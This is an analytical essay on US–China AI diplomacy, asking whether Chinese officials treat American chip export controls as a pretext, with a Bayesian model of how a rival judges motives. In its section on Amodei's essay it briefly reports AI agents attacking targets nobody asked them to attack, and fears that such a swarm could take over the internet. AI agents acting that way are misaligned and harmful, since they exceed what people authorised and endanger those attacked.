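The first official US–China meeting on AI, held behind closed doors in Geneva on 14 May 2024, is the closest the public record comes to showing what the two sides say in private. The Japan Times (2024) reported that roughly nine officials from each side talked for seven hours, and that both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer.

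The two governments published different accounts. The White House (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the US had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, but did not mention export controls. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania published its account on WeChat, and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated it. Most of the text is about risks, governance and the role of the United Nations, but one sentence records China's "stern stance" on American restrictions. The original is harsher than the translation, which renders *daya* (打压, "suppression") as "pressure". A day later, the state-run Global Times made the same complaint more forcefully in *US needs to abandon hypocrisy in AI cooperation with China* (2024).

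In later American accounts, chips dominated the meeting. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report that draws on four attendees, describes Chinese officials dismissing American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turning to export controls. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on the National Security Council under President Biden, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the US sent leading technical experts, while China sent "diplomats who complained about U.S. export controls on AI chips". Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, also describes Chinese foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. McGuire thinks an effective safety agreement is out of reach for now and Singer is more hopeful, so their similar accounts are some evidence that the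 Chinese side focused on chips, though both may have heard this from the same participants.

McGuire's contrast between experts and diplomats is too simple, because China did not send only diplomats. A Foreign Ministry diplomat, Yang Tao, led the Chinese side, but both governments say it also included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the state planning commission. Two policy officials led the American side, which came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. A list of ministries doesn't show who understood the technology or who spoke most. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also calls the delegations mismatched. The Commerce Department issues the export controls, so its presence gave the Chinese officials a reason to bring them up.

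Poor preparation could explain much of what went wrong. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), the former White House official Ryan Hass calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* quotes an American official who said beforehand that the talks would focus on risk and safety, but would also let each side "directly communicate respective areas of concern". Chinese officials whose main concern was chips could fairly have taken that as an invitation to raise the subject.

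Chinese officials made the same complaint in private as in public. This is weak evidence that they believed it, because officials who were only bargaining would also have raised it with the people who could change the controls. Records of what Chinese officials tell one another would be much better evidence, but none are public. No Chinese official in these accounts says that the Americans were only pretending to fear AI. Calling a fear academic means calling it exaggerated or remote, not insincere.

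Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, is the best-placed American witness to what China's leaders thought. In the newspaper report, Sullivan says that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also says that Xi Jinping and Foreign Minister Wang Yi seemed convinced in private that AI required some cooperation, though they felt less urgency than Washington did. These are one negotiator's impressions, and Sullivan has an interest in showing that the diplomacy was worthwhile. If they are accurate, China's leaders took the danger seriously but still distrusted American proposals about it. They distrusted American limits in general, so the reasons Washington gave for its chip controls may not have caused that distrust.

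### The price of acting on the belief

Officials give up almost nothing by making a press statement, so stronger evidence that China believes the accusation would be cases in which it gave up something valuable because it doubted American motives. The two years without official AI talks after Geneva are not a clear example, because the gap was not simply China's choice. Sullivan says that the incoming Trump team showed little interest in continuing the talks.

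The Geneva talks offered China little to refuse, because the American official quoted by Radio Free Asia had ruled out any "particular deliverables" in advance. Singer mentions one trade that was rejected in 2024, "chips for safety", in which the US would have eased its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. If Chinese officials wanted that trade, they were bargaining, but they may also have believed the accusation, since the chips would have been worth having whatever they thought of American motives.

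In November 2024, Biden and Xi stated that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate because China was sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk and reluctant to separate itself from Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere. Distrust may have caused some of the delay, but it did not prevent the statement. Chinese officials could easily have refused if they had been certain that every American proposal was a trap.

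China has given up more to keep Americans from acquiring its technology. According to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), China blocked Meta's purchase of the Chinese-founded AI company Manus on 27 April 2026, so the sellers lost their deal. Chinese regulators also suspect some Nvidia chips of containing hidden controls and have discouraged companies from buying them. This helps Chinese chipmakers, which offsets part of the cost.

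China could have made either decision without believing that the restrictions were a pretext. A government that fully accepted Washington's national security reasons would still have grounds to keep a promising company from a rival and to distrust the rival's hardware. Evidence of that belief would have to come from a refusal that rivalry alone did not explain, such as rejecting a safety measure that would protect China without weakening its competitive position.

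### Timing: chip self-sufficiency and older distrust

Defenders of the October 2022 chip controls often argue that China had decided to make its own chips long before then, and the dates support them. The Chinese government published guidelines for developing the chip industry in 2014 and set up a national fund to invest in it the same year. In 2015 it made semiconductors a priority in its industrial plan, "Made in China 2025".

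The 2022 export controls may still have sped up China's effort to replace foreign chips, even if they did not start it. Measuring that effect would require knowing how quickly Chinese companies would have replaced foreign chips had they been free to buy them. The year 2022 is also a doubtful starting point, because Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and the US and its allies had restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China since the Cold War. Chinese planners in 2014 could have been reacting to those equipment restrictions.

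China's push to make its own chips has little to do with whether it sees the US controls as a pretext. A Chinese company that can't buy an Nvidia chip will look for a Chinese one even if it thinks the Americans are sincere, so stating the purpose of the controls honestly would not change the push for self-sufficiency.

Timing matters more for China's reluctance to accept limits on weapons. McGuire says China has long refused substantive arms control with the US, and expects Beijing to treat any limit on its AI as a form of arms control. If so, Beijing would have distrusted American proposals on AI even without the chip controls, and only the additional distrust can be attributed to the controls or the reasons given for them.

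McGuire adds that prominent strategists in the People's Liberation Army treat arms control as a "struggle" in which strong countries try to keep their lead, and that they think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Military writers addressing their own officers have less reason to bargain than a spokesperson addressing Washington, so their work is closer to private speech. But McGuire names no works and gives no dates, and "struggle" (*douzheng*, 斗争) is a common word in Communist Party writing of every kind. The passage supports the view that some of the distrust is old, but strategists don't negotiate AI agreements, and it doesn't show how much of the distrust China's diplomats share.

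McGuire also offers an explanation that doesn't depend on American motives, which is that American and Soviet leaders learned to take arms control seriously from the Cuban Missile Crisis, whereas China has had no similar experience. This is debatable, because China's leaders feared a Soviet nuclear attack during the border conflict of 1969. But if China's reluctance comes partly from a lack of fear, a frightening AI accident might do more to overcome it than any change in how Washington explains its controls.

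### Consistency: China's own export controls on AI

In July 2026, Chinese officials were considering restrictions much like those they condemned. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), relying on a Reuters report, says the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export controls on closed and open-source models. Weaker models would have needed a simple licence, and stronger ones would have faced closer monitoring. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) describes a later Financial Times report that the proposals also covered training data and chip designs.

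The ministry also discussed harsher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, in the same month as it denounced possible American sanctions over distillation.

The proposals, published as a draft on 16 October, would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, with 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It would restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) or with certain world-leading capabilities. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft does not cover technology already in the public domain or access to Chinese models through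 websites, apps and programming interfaces. The ministry took comments until 15 November, but required companies to register certain overseas transfers from the day of publication.

The ministry justified the draft partly by the dangers of AI. It wanted to prevent "misuse and abuse", keep AI under human control, and stop the spread of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. American officials could have given the same reasons for the June order on Anthropic's models. Competition was also a reason for the draft. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) lists protecting core technologies alongside national security. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan says the catalogue safeguards China's economic and technological interests and keeps its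 best technologies from being "cherry-picked" by others.

This is bundling by the definitions used for American measures. The same catalogue restricts AI models, partly for safety reasons, and methods of making solar cells, which pose no comparable danger but are a field China leads. The exemption for online access is also consistent with both safety and commercial motives. A company can monitor foreign customers who use a model on its servers and cut them off, which it can't do once they have a copy. But the exemption also lets DeepSeek and Alibaba keep selling abroad.

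The ministry says that the revision is routine and aimed at no particular country, but it has restricted particular companies partly in response to other governments' measures. In June, MOFCOM (2026) justified restrictions on ten American entities on grounds of national security and non-proliferation, and also as a response to Washington's listing of Chinese companies as military. A month later, MOFCOM (2026) gave similar reasons for restricting 14 European entities, the day after the European Union put 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong on a sanctions list. Non-proliferation alone does not explain that timing. Because the ministry openly gave retaliation as one of its reasons, the restrictions show mixed motives rather than a clear case of pretext.

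This weakens China's complaint, because a government that keeps its best models at home for security reasons can't object in principle to others doing the same. China can still object to how far American rules reach, since the US also regulates sales between other countries, while the draft governs what leaves China. But that objection is awkward too, because China claimed authority over some goods made abroad in the rare-earth rules it announced in October 2025.

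Chinese officials' inconsistency could mean either that they believe their accusation or that they don't. Officials who cite security to protect an industry may assume that Americans do the same, and so make the accusation sincerely. Or they may know from their own work that real fear and commercial interest often go together, and so know that the accusation is too simple. In either case, the accusation could still be true of Washington.

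Many Chinese officials probably believe that Washington wants to hold China back, and probably also use the complaint to bargain. The belief doesn't require much suspicion, because BIS itself named slowing China's development of military AI as an aim of its 2024 controls. There is much less evidence that they think American fears about AI are invented. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects Chinese views from around the May 2026 summit. It includes an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent think tank, that cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of AI's growing risks.

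In the same collection, Cai Cuihong, the Fudan scholar who favours narrow cooperation, warns that AI security could become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. Cai also warns that China would not accept compliance rules that the US defined alone. An American negotiator could address many of these concerns in the text of an agreement without first proving anything about American motives.

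### American suspicion of Chinese proposals

Some American analysts make a similar accusation about China's calls for cooperation on AI safety. McGuire thinks Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants limits on AI because it intends to cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to the treaty. They add that China is behind in several critical areas and so would gain if everyone else slowed down.

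Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment gave a milder explanation before the Geneva meeting. Zhao thought China hoped to gain insight and influence from international discussions and to look like a responsible power (South China Morning Post, 2024). A government can have these motives and still be worried about AI.

The same four questions apply to these suspicions. On timing, CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) dates the unofficial talks between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution to October 2019, three years before the chip controls. Chinese interest in the subject therefore did not begin as a way to get those controls lifted. But the Chinese participants in such talks don't speak for their government, which may have developed other motives since.

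Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found its results similar to his company's. The lab did this without any deal on chips, which suggests some real concern. But testing a model requires much less sacrifice than agreeing to hold one back, so the tests are weak evidence of whether China would keep a promise that went against its other interests.

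Chinese officials' reported remarks in Geneva fit McGuire's suspicion better than Dodge and Hochberg's. A government that hoped to use fear of AI to slow the US would have had good reason to play up the danger of losing control of it. The officials called that danger academic and asked about chips. They may have wanted the technology, as McGuire thinks, or they may have considered the export controls a more urgent problem.

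Washington also has trouble being consistent. MacCarthy and Schonander warn American negotiators not to use safety talks to press China to restrict its open-source models. Beijing would see that as a backdoor way of holding back its companies, and the US encourages open models at home.

The two suspicions can reinforce each other even if both governments are sincere. When a Chinese official raises chip controls at a safety meeting, the Americans may conclude that he mainly wants access to chips. If they then refuse to discuss the controls, he may conclude that they are there to protect their lead.

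## Identifying the features that make a restriction look like a pretext

A government that restricts AI for safety benefits from knowing which of its choices make a rival doubt its motive. The rival has good reason to suspect choices that a government with another motive would make much more often than an honest one. Other choices are only unwelcome to the rival, and an honest government would make them too.

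### A model of the observer

Suppose an observer in Beijing thinks the restricting state is either a safety state, which wants to lower the chance of serious harm from AI, or a competitive state, which wants to keep or widen its lead. The observer has to infer the type from what the state does. By Bayes' rule, each act multiplies the odds that it is a safety state by P(act | safety state) ÷ P(act | competitive state), so an act that both types are equally likely to take leaves the odds unchanged, however much it hurts China.

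The numbers here are invented. The observer starts by giving "safety" a 40 per cent chance, or odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67. The state then restricts exports of AI chips. A safety state would do this with probability 0.7 and a competitive state with probability 0.9, so the odds fall to 0.67 × 0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 0.52, and the chance of "safety" falls to about 34 per cent. The restriction alone lowers the estimate only slightly because either type of state would probably impose it. The observer learns more from what the state does next.

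| Next act | Probability if safety state | Probability if competitive state | Chance of "safety" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells exemptions | 0.1 | 0.4 | 11% |
| Does not sell exemptions | 0.9 | 0.6 | 44% |
| Binds its own firms equally | 0.5 | 0.1 | 72% |
| Leaves its own firms unbound | 0.5 | 0.9 | 22% |

A state gains more credibility by binding its own firms than it loses by leaving them unbound. Half of the states motivated by safety would fail to bind their firms, perhaps because a legislature refused, but very few states motivated by competition would accept the burden. Equal limits are therefore a costly signal, meaning an act that a sincere state would consider worth the burden and an insincere one would not.

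The estimate for a state that sold exemptions and also bound its own firms would end at 39 per cent, almost where it began. This calculation assumes that the two acts are independent given the state's type, but real acts often aren't. For example, officials who talk about winning a race also tend to oppose rules for their own companies, so an observer who counts the talk and the missing rules as separate evidence will become too suspicious.

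The starting estimate matters as much as the evidence. An observer who began at 10 per cent instead of 40 would reach only 30 per cent after seeing the same restriction followed by equal limits. Chinese strategists have historical reasons to start low. *Negotiating Primacy* (Texas National Security Review, 2025) argues that the Reagan and Bush administrations used the language of "strategic stability" in arms control while changing its substance to shift the nuclear balance in America's favour. The Soviet Union still signed the START I treaty in 1991, so a rival may reach an agreement with a state even if that state's professed concern for stability also serves its own interests.

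### The aim of the largest possible lead

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change of aim. He said Washington had followed a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He also said sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and concluded that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries.

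This aim looks competitive because it has no limit. A government worried about a particular danger would try to keep a rival below the capability level where the danger begins, and would gain nothing from holding it further back. But Sullivan's stated reason was military modernisation, not AI safety, and officials who sincerely fear a rival's army may well want the largest lead they can get. The speech is therefore strong evidence against a later claim that the chip controls were mainly about AI accidents, but much weaker evidence that the military reason was a pretext.

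The thresholds have also moved. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Triolo, who advises companies on China, writes that officials first targeted chips for training the most advanced models, then tightened the limits in 2023 after Nvidia modified its products to comply. In April 2025 they restricted the H20, another compliant chip, which had turned out to be well suited to running models after training. Triolo adds that the 2022 rule counted 16- and 14-nanometre logic chips as advanced when leading manufacturers were already making them at 7 and 5 nanometres. Closing loopholes could explain the changing thresholds for finished chips, but not why the 2022 rule covered older logic chips. Older chips also have military uses, though, which could be a security reason for restricting them.

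Some of the people behind the controls had thought about catastrophic risks from AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing a report in WIRED, traces key work on the controls to a small group that included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. It also describes a belief, popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT, that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain lasting dominance. People who believed that could both fear AI and want to lead in it, which a model with only two types can't represent.

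Chinese readers noticed the speech. In a commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN that November, Lamb (2022) discussed it alongside the new US National Security Strategy, which he accused of a "Cold War mentality". The opening line of the Trump administration's *AI Action Plan*, about a race for global dominance, may have done more harm to Chinese supporters of AI safety. Transformer reports that Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the administration published the plan in the summer of 2025. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

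According to this one remark, reported second-hand, the plan's open statement of a competitive aim weakened the Chinese participants who wanted safety rules. Openly competitive language can damage cooperation even when nobody is misled about the motive.

### Licences for a share of the revenue

The model's exemptions have a real counterpart. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. Nvidia and AMD then agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling such chips to China.

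For the more powerful H200, the government's share is 25 per cent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress in December 2026 that Trump had personally asked for 50 per cent, Huang had offered 15, and they had settled on 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang said Trump saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States".

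If a chip would help the Chinese army or make a dangerous model easier to build, a payment to the US government doesn't make the sale any safer. A state concerned with safety might allow the sale if it decided the risk was small, but it would have no safety reason to charge for it or haggle over a percentage.

American politicians drew a similar conclusion. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either." His criticism suggests the arrangement looks bad even to people who support the controls and have no reason to side with Beijing.

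A more favourable explanation is that some officials in the Trump administration thought the chip controls were a mistake. According to Transformer, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than to push China into building its own. Officials who held this view might have allowed the sales even without a share of the proceeds, and taken one because they could. Their motive would still be competitive, but it would be weak evidence of why a different administration imposed the controls in 2022. The deals are better evidence of how the present government might treat a safety rule once someone offers it money.

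The deals also don't fit well with wanting the largest possible lead, since every H200 sold to China narrows it. In the model, a competitive state is more likely than a safety state to sell exemptions only because revenue and market share count as competitive aims. A state that cared only about its lead would refuse to sell, as a safety state would.

Few chips have been sold. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. China let in the first deliveries in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company had a US license for perhaps 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By 18 November,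 Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite American approval, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The small volume limits the effect on Chinese AI, but an observer judging motives will care more that Washington was willing to allow the sales.

### One target country, few domestic limits and the timing

A model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous wherever the developer has its headquarters. A rule written only to prevent such accidents would be based on the buyer's safeguards, and would restrict a careless American laboratory more than a careful Chinese one. The chip controls and Anthropic's access policy instead depend largely on the buyer's location and ownership. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said the company was the only frontier AI company to refuse access to firms anywhere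 in the world whose majority owners are in restricted regions such as China.

Such targeting counts against a claim that a restriction is meant to prevent accidents. It hardly counts against a claim that the purpose is military, because officials who fear the Chinese army will naturally write rules about China. Chhabra justified the chip controls as a way of maintaining the lead, calling access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party "close the gap".

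The shortage of domestic limits is more informative, partly because of the reasons Americans gave for it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Transformer quotes Sacks saying that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them, warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". A Chinese reader could reasonably infer that many influential Americans put the race ahead of safety.

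The inference has limits, because half of all safety states in the model leave their own firms unbound, and real governments may fail to pass laws that their officials want. California later passed a milder law, SB 53. Trump's White House has also moved somewhat. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators. But encouraging companies is much easier for a government than passing a law. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the US would keep its lead under bills like SB 53, which largely require companies to disclose information. If that is right, the lack of a federal law is more suspicious, since a safety state could have passed one like SB 53 without giving up its lead.

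Timing is the weakest of these signs of pretext. American agencies made their accusation of distillation in September 2026, about two weeks before Trump was due to meet Xi, and Amodei published an essay calling for tighter restrictions a few days after the accusation. A state might make accusations before a summit either to gain a competitive advantage in the talks or to get its safety concerns on the agenda. The timing may also be a coincidence, since agencies publish reports when they finish them. Amodei doesn't control the government's calendar, so the fact that his essay came soon after the accusation is poor evidence of a plan.

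### Amodei's case for slowing down while ahead

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) is a difficult case for the observer because it calls for a global slowdown, cooperation with China and a wider American lead. According to Amodei, two things had changed his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that progress had become much faster since about that summer because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

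He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that others could check whether it was keeping its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the problem of verifying that they complied. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

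Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn what could go wrong, but that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

In this argument, the lead is the time available for this work. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the essay as saying that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more, Chinese projects would pull ahead, and Amodei expects those projects to take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid. Suppose the US is eight months ahead and researchers need twelve months to make the next generation of models safe.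 The US can slow down for eight months by itself. It can get the other four by widening its lead or persuading China to slow down too.

On this reasoning, a wider lead and an agreement with China are two ways to get the same thing, and Amodei wants both. He called for restrictions on chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation that would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", and said that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation. In the follow-up essay of November 2026, he described his policy as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

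Others had made parts of the case before. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), argues that "Every month of lead will matter for safety too", because countries in a close race would abandon caution. Anthropic wrote in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that a large lead would also help it engage Chinese experts on safety, although whether restrictions give that leverage is a separate question.

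Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives some support to the idea that the US has time to slow down. Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and thinks this matters more than a lead of a few months in research. A country with that much computing power could slow its most dangerous research and still stay ahead. But the estimate also gives a reason to question Amodei's proposal, because if the US can already do this, it has less need to widen its lead for the sake of safety. Amodei's defenders could reply that the advantage depends partly on keeping the export controls.

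Bauschard objects that a lead may not improve safety at all. Amodei doesn't specify which capabilities the US must lead in, by how much or for how long, and a small advantage on a benchmark may not translate into military power. An overwhelming lead could also frighten China into acting, perhaps against Taiwan, before the advantage became permanent, which would use up some of the time the lead was supposed to provide.

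### The Chinese replies to Amodei

Asked about Amodei's essay, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI, and that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to ABC News. The ministry said little about Amodei's motives. It objected to the essay's effect, and that objection would apply even if he was sincere.

The newspaper Global Times directly accused him of pretext. Its editorial said the essay might appear to be about global AI security but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and amounted to a "Cold War playbook". The next day, its news article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) gave several experts' reasons for distrusting the essay.

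Xiang Ligang, a commentator on technology policy, found the argument contradictory because Amodei acknowledged that he needed China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. The two aims are consistent if a lead gives more time for safety work. But they make a poor offer to Beijing, which would be helping to secure a slowdown that left it further behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want the US to press for a mutual slowdown but think China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

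Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the same difficulty, without questioning anyone's sincerity, in an Associated Press report that ABC News carried. Lee said that from Beijing's perspective, it is unclear what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the US restricts access to the most advanced computing power. This would remain unclear even if Beijing fully trusted Amodei's honesty.

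Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, objected that the proposals combined safety, national security, industrial competition and commercial interests in one framework. An author could partly answer this objection by saying which purpose each measure served. Liu also argued that portraying AI as decisive for national security raises the value of companies like Anthropic, but he added that people should take AI's long-term risks seriously. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that Amodei's remarks reflected several considerations, including a wish to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source competitors.

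Amodei gets similar criticism at home. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but says that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also thinks nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally. Readers who already trust Amodei see responsible leadership in it, while those who don't trust him see a sales pitch. In the model's terms, the essay has a likelihood ratio near 1 for both groups, so it barely changes their opinion.

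Chinese officials trying to judge Washington can also discount Amodei's essay because he doesn't speak for the government. The day after he published it, Trump played down calls for the government to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Xiang argued that Amodei's position still reflected the views of some US officials. That is true of the export controls Amodei supports, but much less true of the slowdown that was supposed to justify a lead on safety grounds.

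### If a lead does buy time for safety

In the two-type model, wanting a lead counts as a competitive motive. If Amodei is right that a lead gives the leader more time, a state motivated by safety would want one too, and several suspicious features would be much weaker evidence of a competitive motive.

| Feature | If a lead does not help safety | If a lead buys time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the largest possible lead | Strong evidence of a competitive motive | Weak evidence |
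| Restrictions on the nearest rival alone | Some evidence | Little or none |
| Exemptions sold for revenue | Strong evidence | Strong evidence, since sales use up the lead |
| No limits on the leader's own firms | Some evidence | Stronger evidence, since the time goes unused |
| Announcement shortly before talks | Little or none | Little or none |

The change can be large. Suppose the observer who gives "safety" a 34 per cent chance after the first restriction then hears officials call for the largest possible lead. If 20 per cent of safety states would say this, compared with 80 per cent of competitive ones, the chance falls to about 11 per cent. If 70 per cent of safety states would say it, because they think a lead gives them more time, and the competitive figure is still 80 per cent, the chance falls only to 31 per cent.

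These probabilities depend on what sincere officials believe, whether or not it is true. Officials who were wrong about the value of a lead could still restrict chips for the sake of safety. But the Chinese observer also has to accept that Americans really hold the belief, and the conference attendee in ChinaTalk's article found that hard to accept in Amodei's case.

Saying that a lead is for safety proves little, because a competitive state could say the same. A state that wanted the lead for safety would at some point use the extra time to slow its own companies, while a competitive state would keep going. Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would do some of this slowing, with compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules on the pace of frontier development. He also says that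 Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. These steps are some evidence about the company's motives, and would be stronger evidence if they visibly lost it business. They reveal little about the US government, which would have to apply such limits to every American developer before an observer could conclude that it wanted the lead for safety.

### Distrust without any pretext

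Some of China's suspicion would exist even if no American restriction had any of these features. Psychologists use the term reactive devaluation for people's tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) treats it as a barrier to settling conflicts. In an early survey by Lee Ross, Constance Stillinger and their colleagues, Americans judged a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. About 90 per cent thought it even-handed or favourable to the US when told that it came from Ronald Reagan, compared with 80 per cent when told that it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent when told that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

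*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports the same tendency in a far more violent conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when they were told it came from the Palestinians than when they were told it came from the Israeli government. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

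Every group read the same wording, so the difference in ratings came from the supposed author. Marking down an adversary's proposal can be reasonable when its consequences are hard to judge, because the adversary's support is a reason to look for a catch. Chinese officials who see a trap in an American limit on AI may be reasoning this way, without having concluded anything about the chip controls.

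The effect also varies among people on the same side. In the second study, Jewish hawks thought a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not. Chinese officials may differ in the same way, so the reaction to an American proposal could depend heavily on which of them reads it first.

These studies measured opinions in surveys, and professional negotiators with time to examine a text may react less strongly. The studies also didn't vary whether the adversary had previously used a pretext, so they can't show how much a pretext would add to the distrust an adversary's proposal ordinarily meets. But their results mean that if Beijing rejects an American safety proposal after a new round of chip controls, we can't attribute all of its distrust to the controls, because it would probably have distrusted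 the same proposal to some degree without them.

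## Estimating whether the reputation carries over to later agreements

A past pretext prevents a later agreement only if four things happen. The rival must conclude that the old reason was false, blame the other government's general character rather than one decision or minister, apply that judgement to a proposal about something else, and lose enough trust to reject a proposal it would otherwise have accepted. If each step had a 60 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 13 per cent chance (0.6⁴). Because the outcome can be unlikely even when every step is plausible, it helps to look for evidence on each step separately.

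### How a false reason could cost a later agreement

Anne Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2003) explains why states sometimes believe what their rivals' diplomats say. Diplomatic statements are "cheap talk", meaning that a liar can make them as easily as an honest speaker. But states deal with each other repeatedly, and a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate, and to get what it wants, in the near future. A state may therefore admit that it cares little about a small issue so that others will believe it when it says it cares about a large one.

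A safety reason for a restriction is also cheap talk, and Sartori's logic can be adapted to it with a rough inequality. Honesty pays if

*g* < (*p* − *q*) × *v* × *n*

where *g* is what the government gains now by giving a false safety reason, *p* is the chance that the rival will stop believing it if the reason is false, *q* is the same chance if the reason is true, *v* is what a year of being believed about safety is worth, and *n* is the number of years that the disbelief lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *g* is 10, *p* is 0.6, *q* is 0.1, *v* is 4 and *n* is 6. The right-hand side is 12, so the government does better to tell the truth.

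The value of *v* depends on the government's plans. A government that never expects to negotiate about AI safety loses little when a rival stops believing what it says about safety, and the rival can work this out too.

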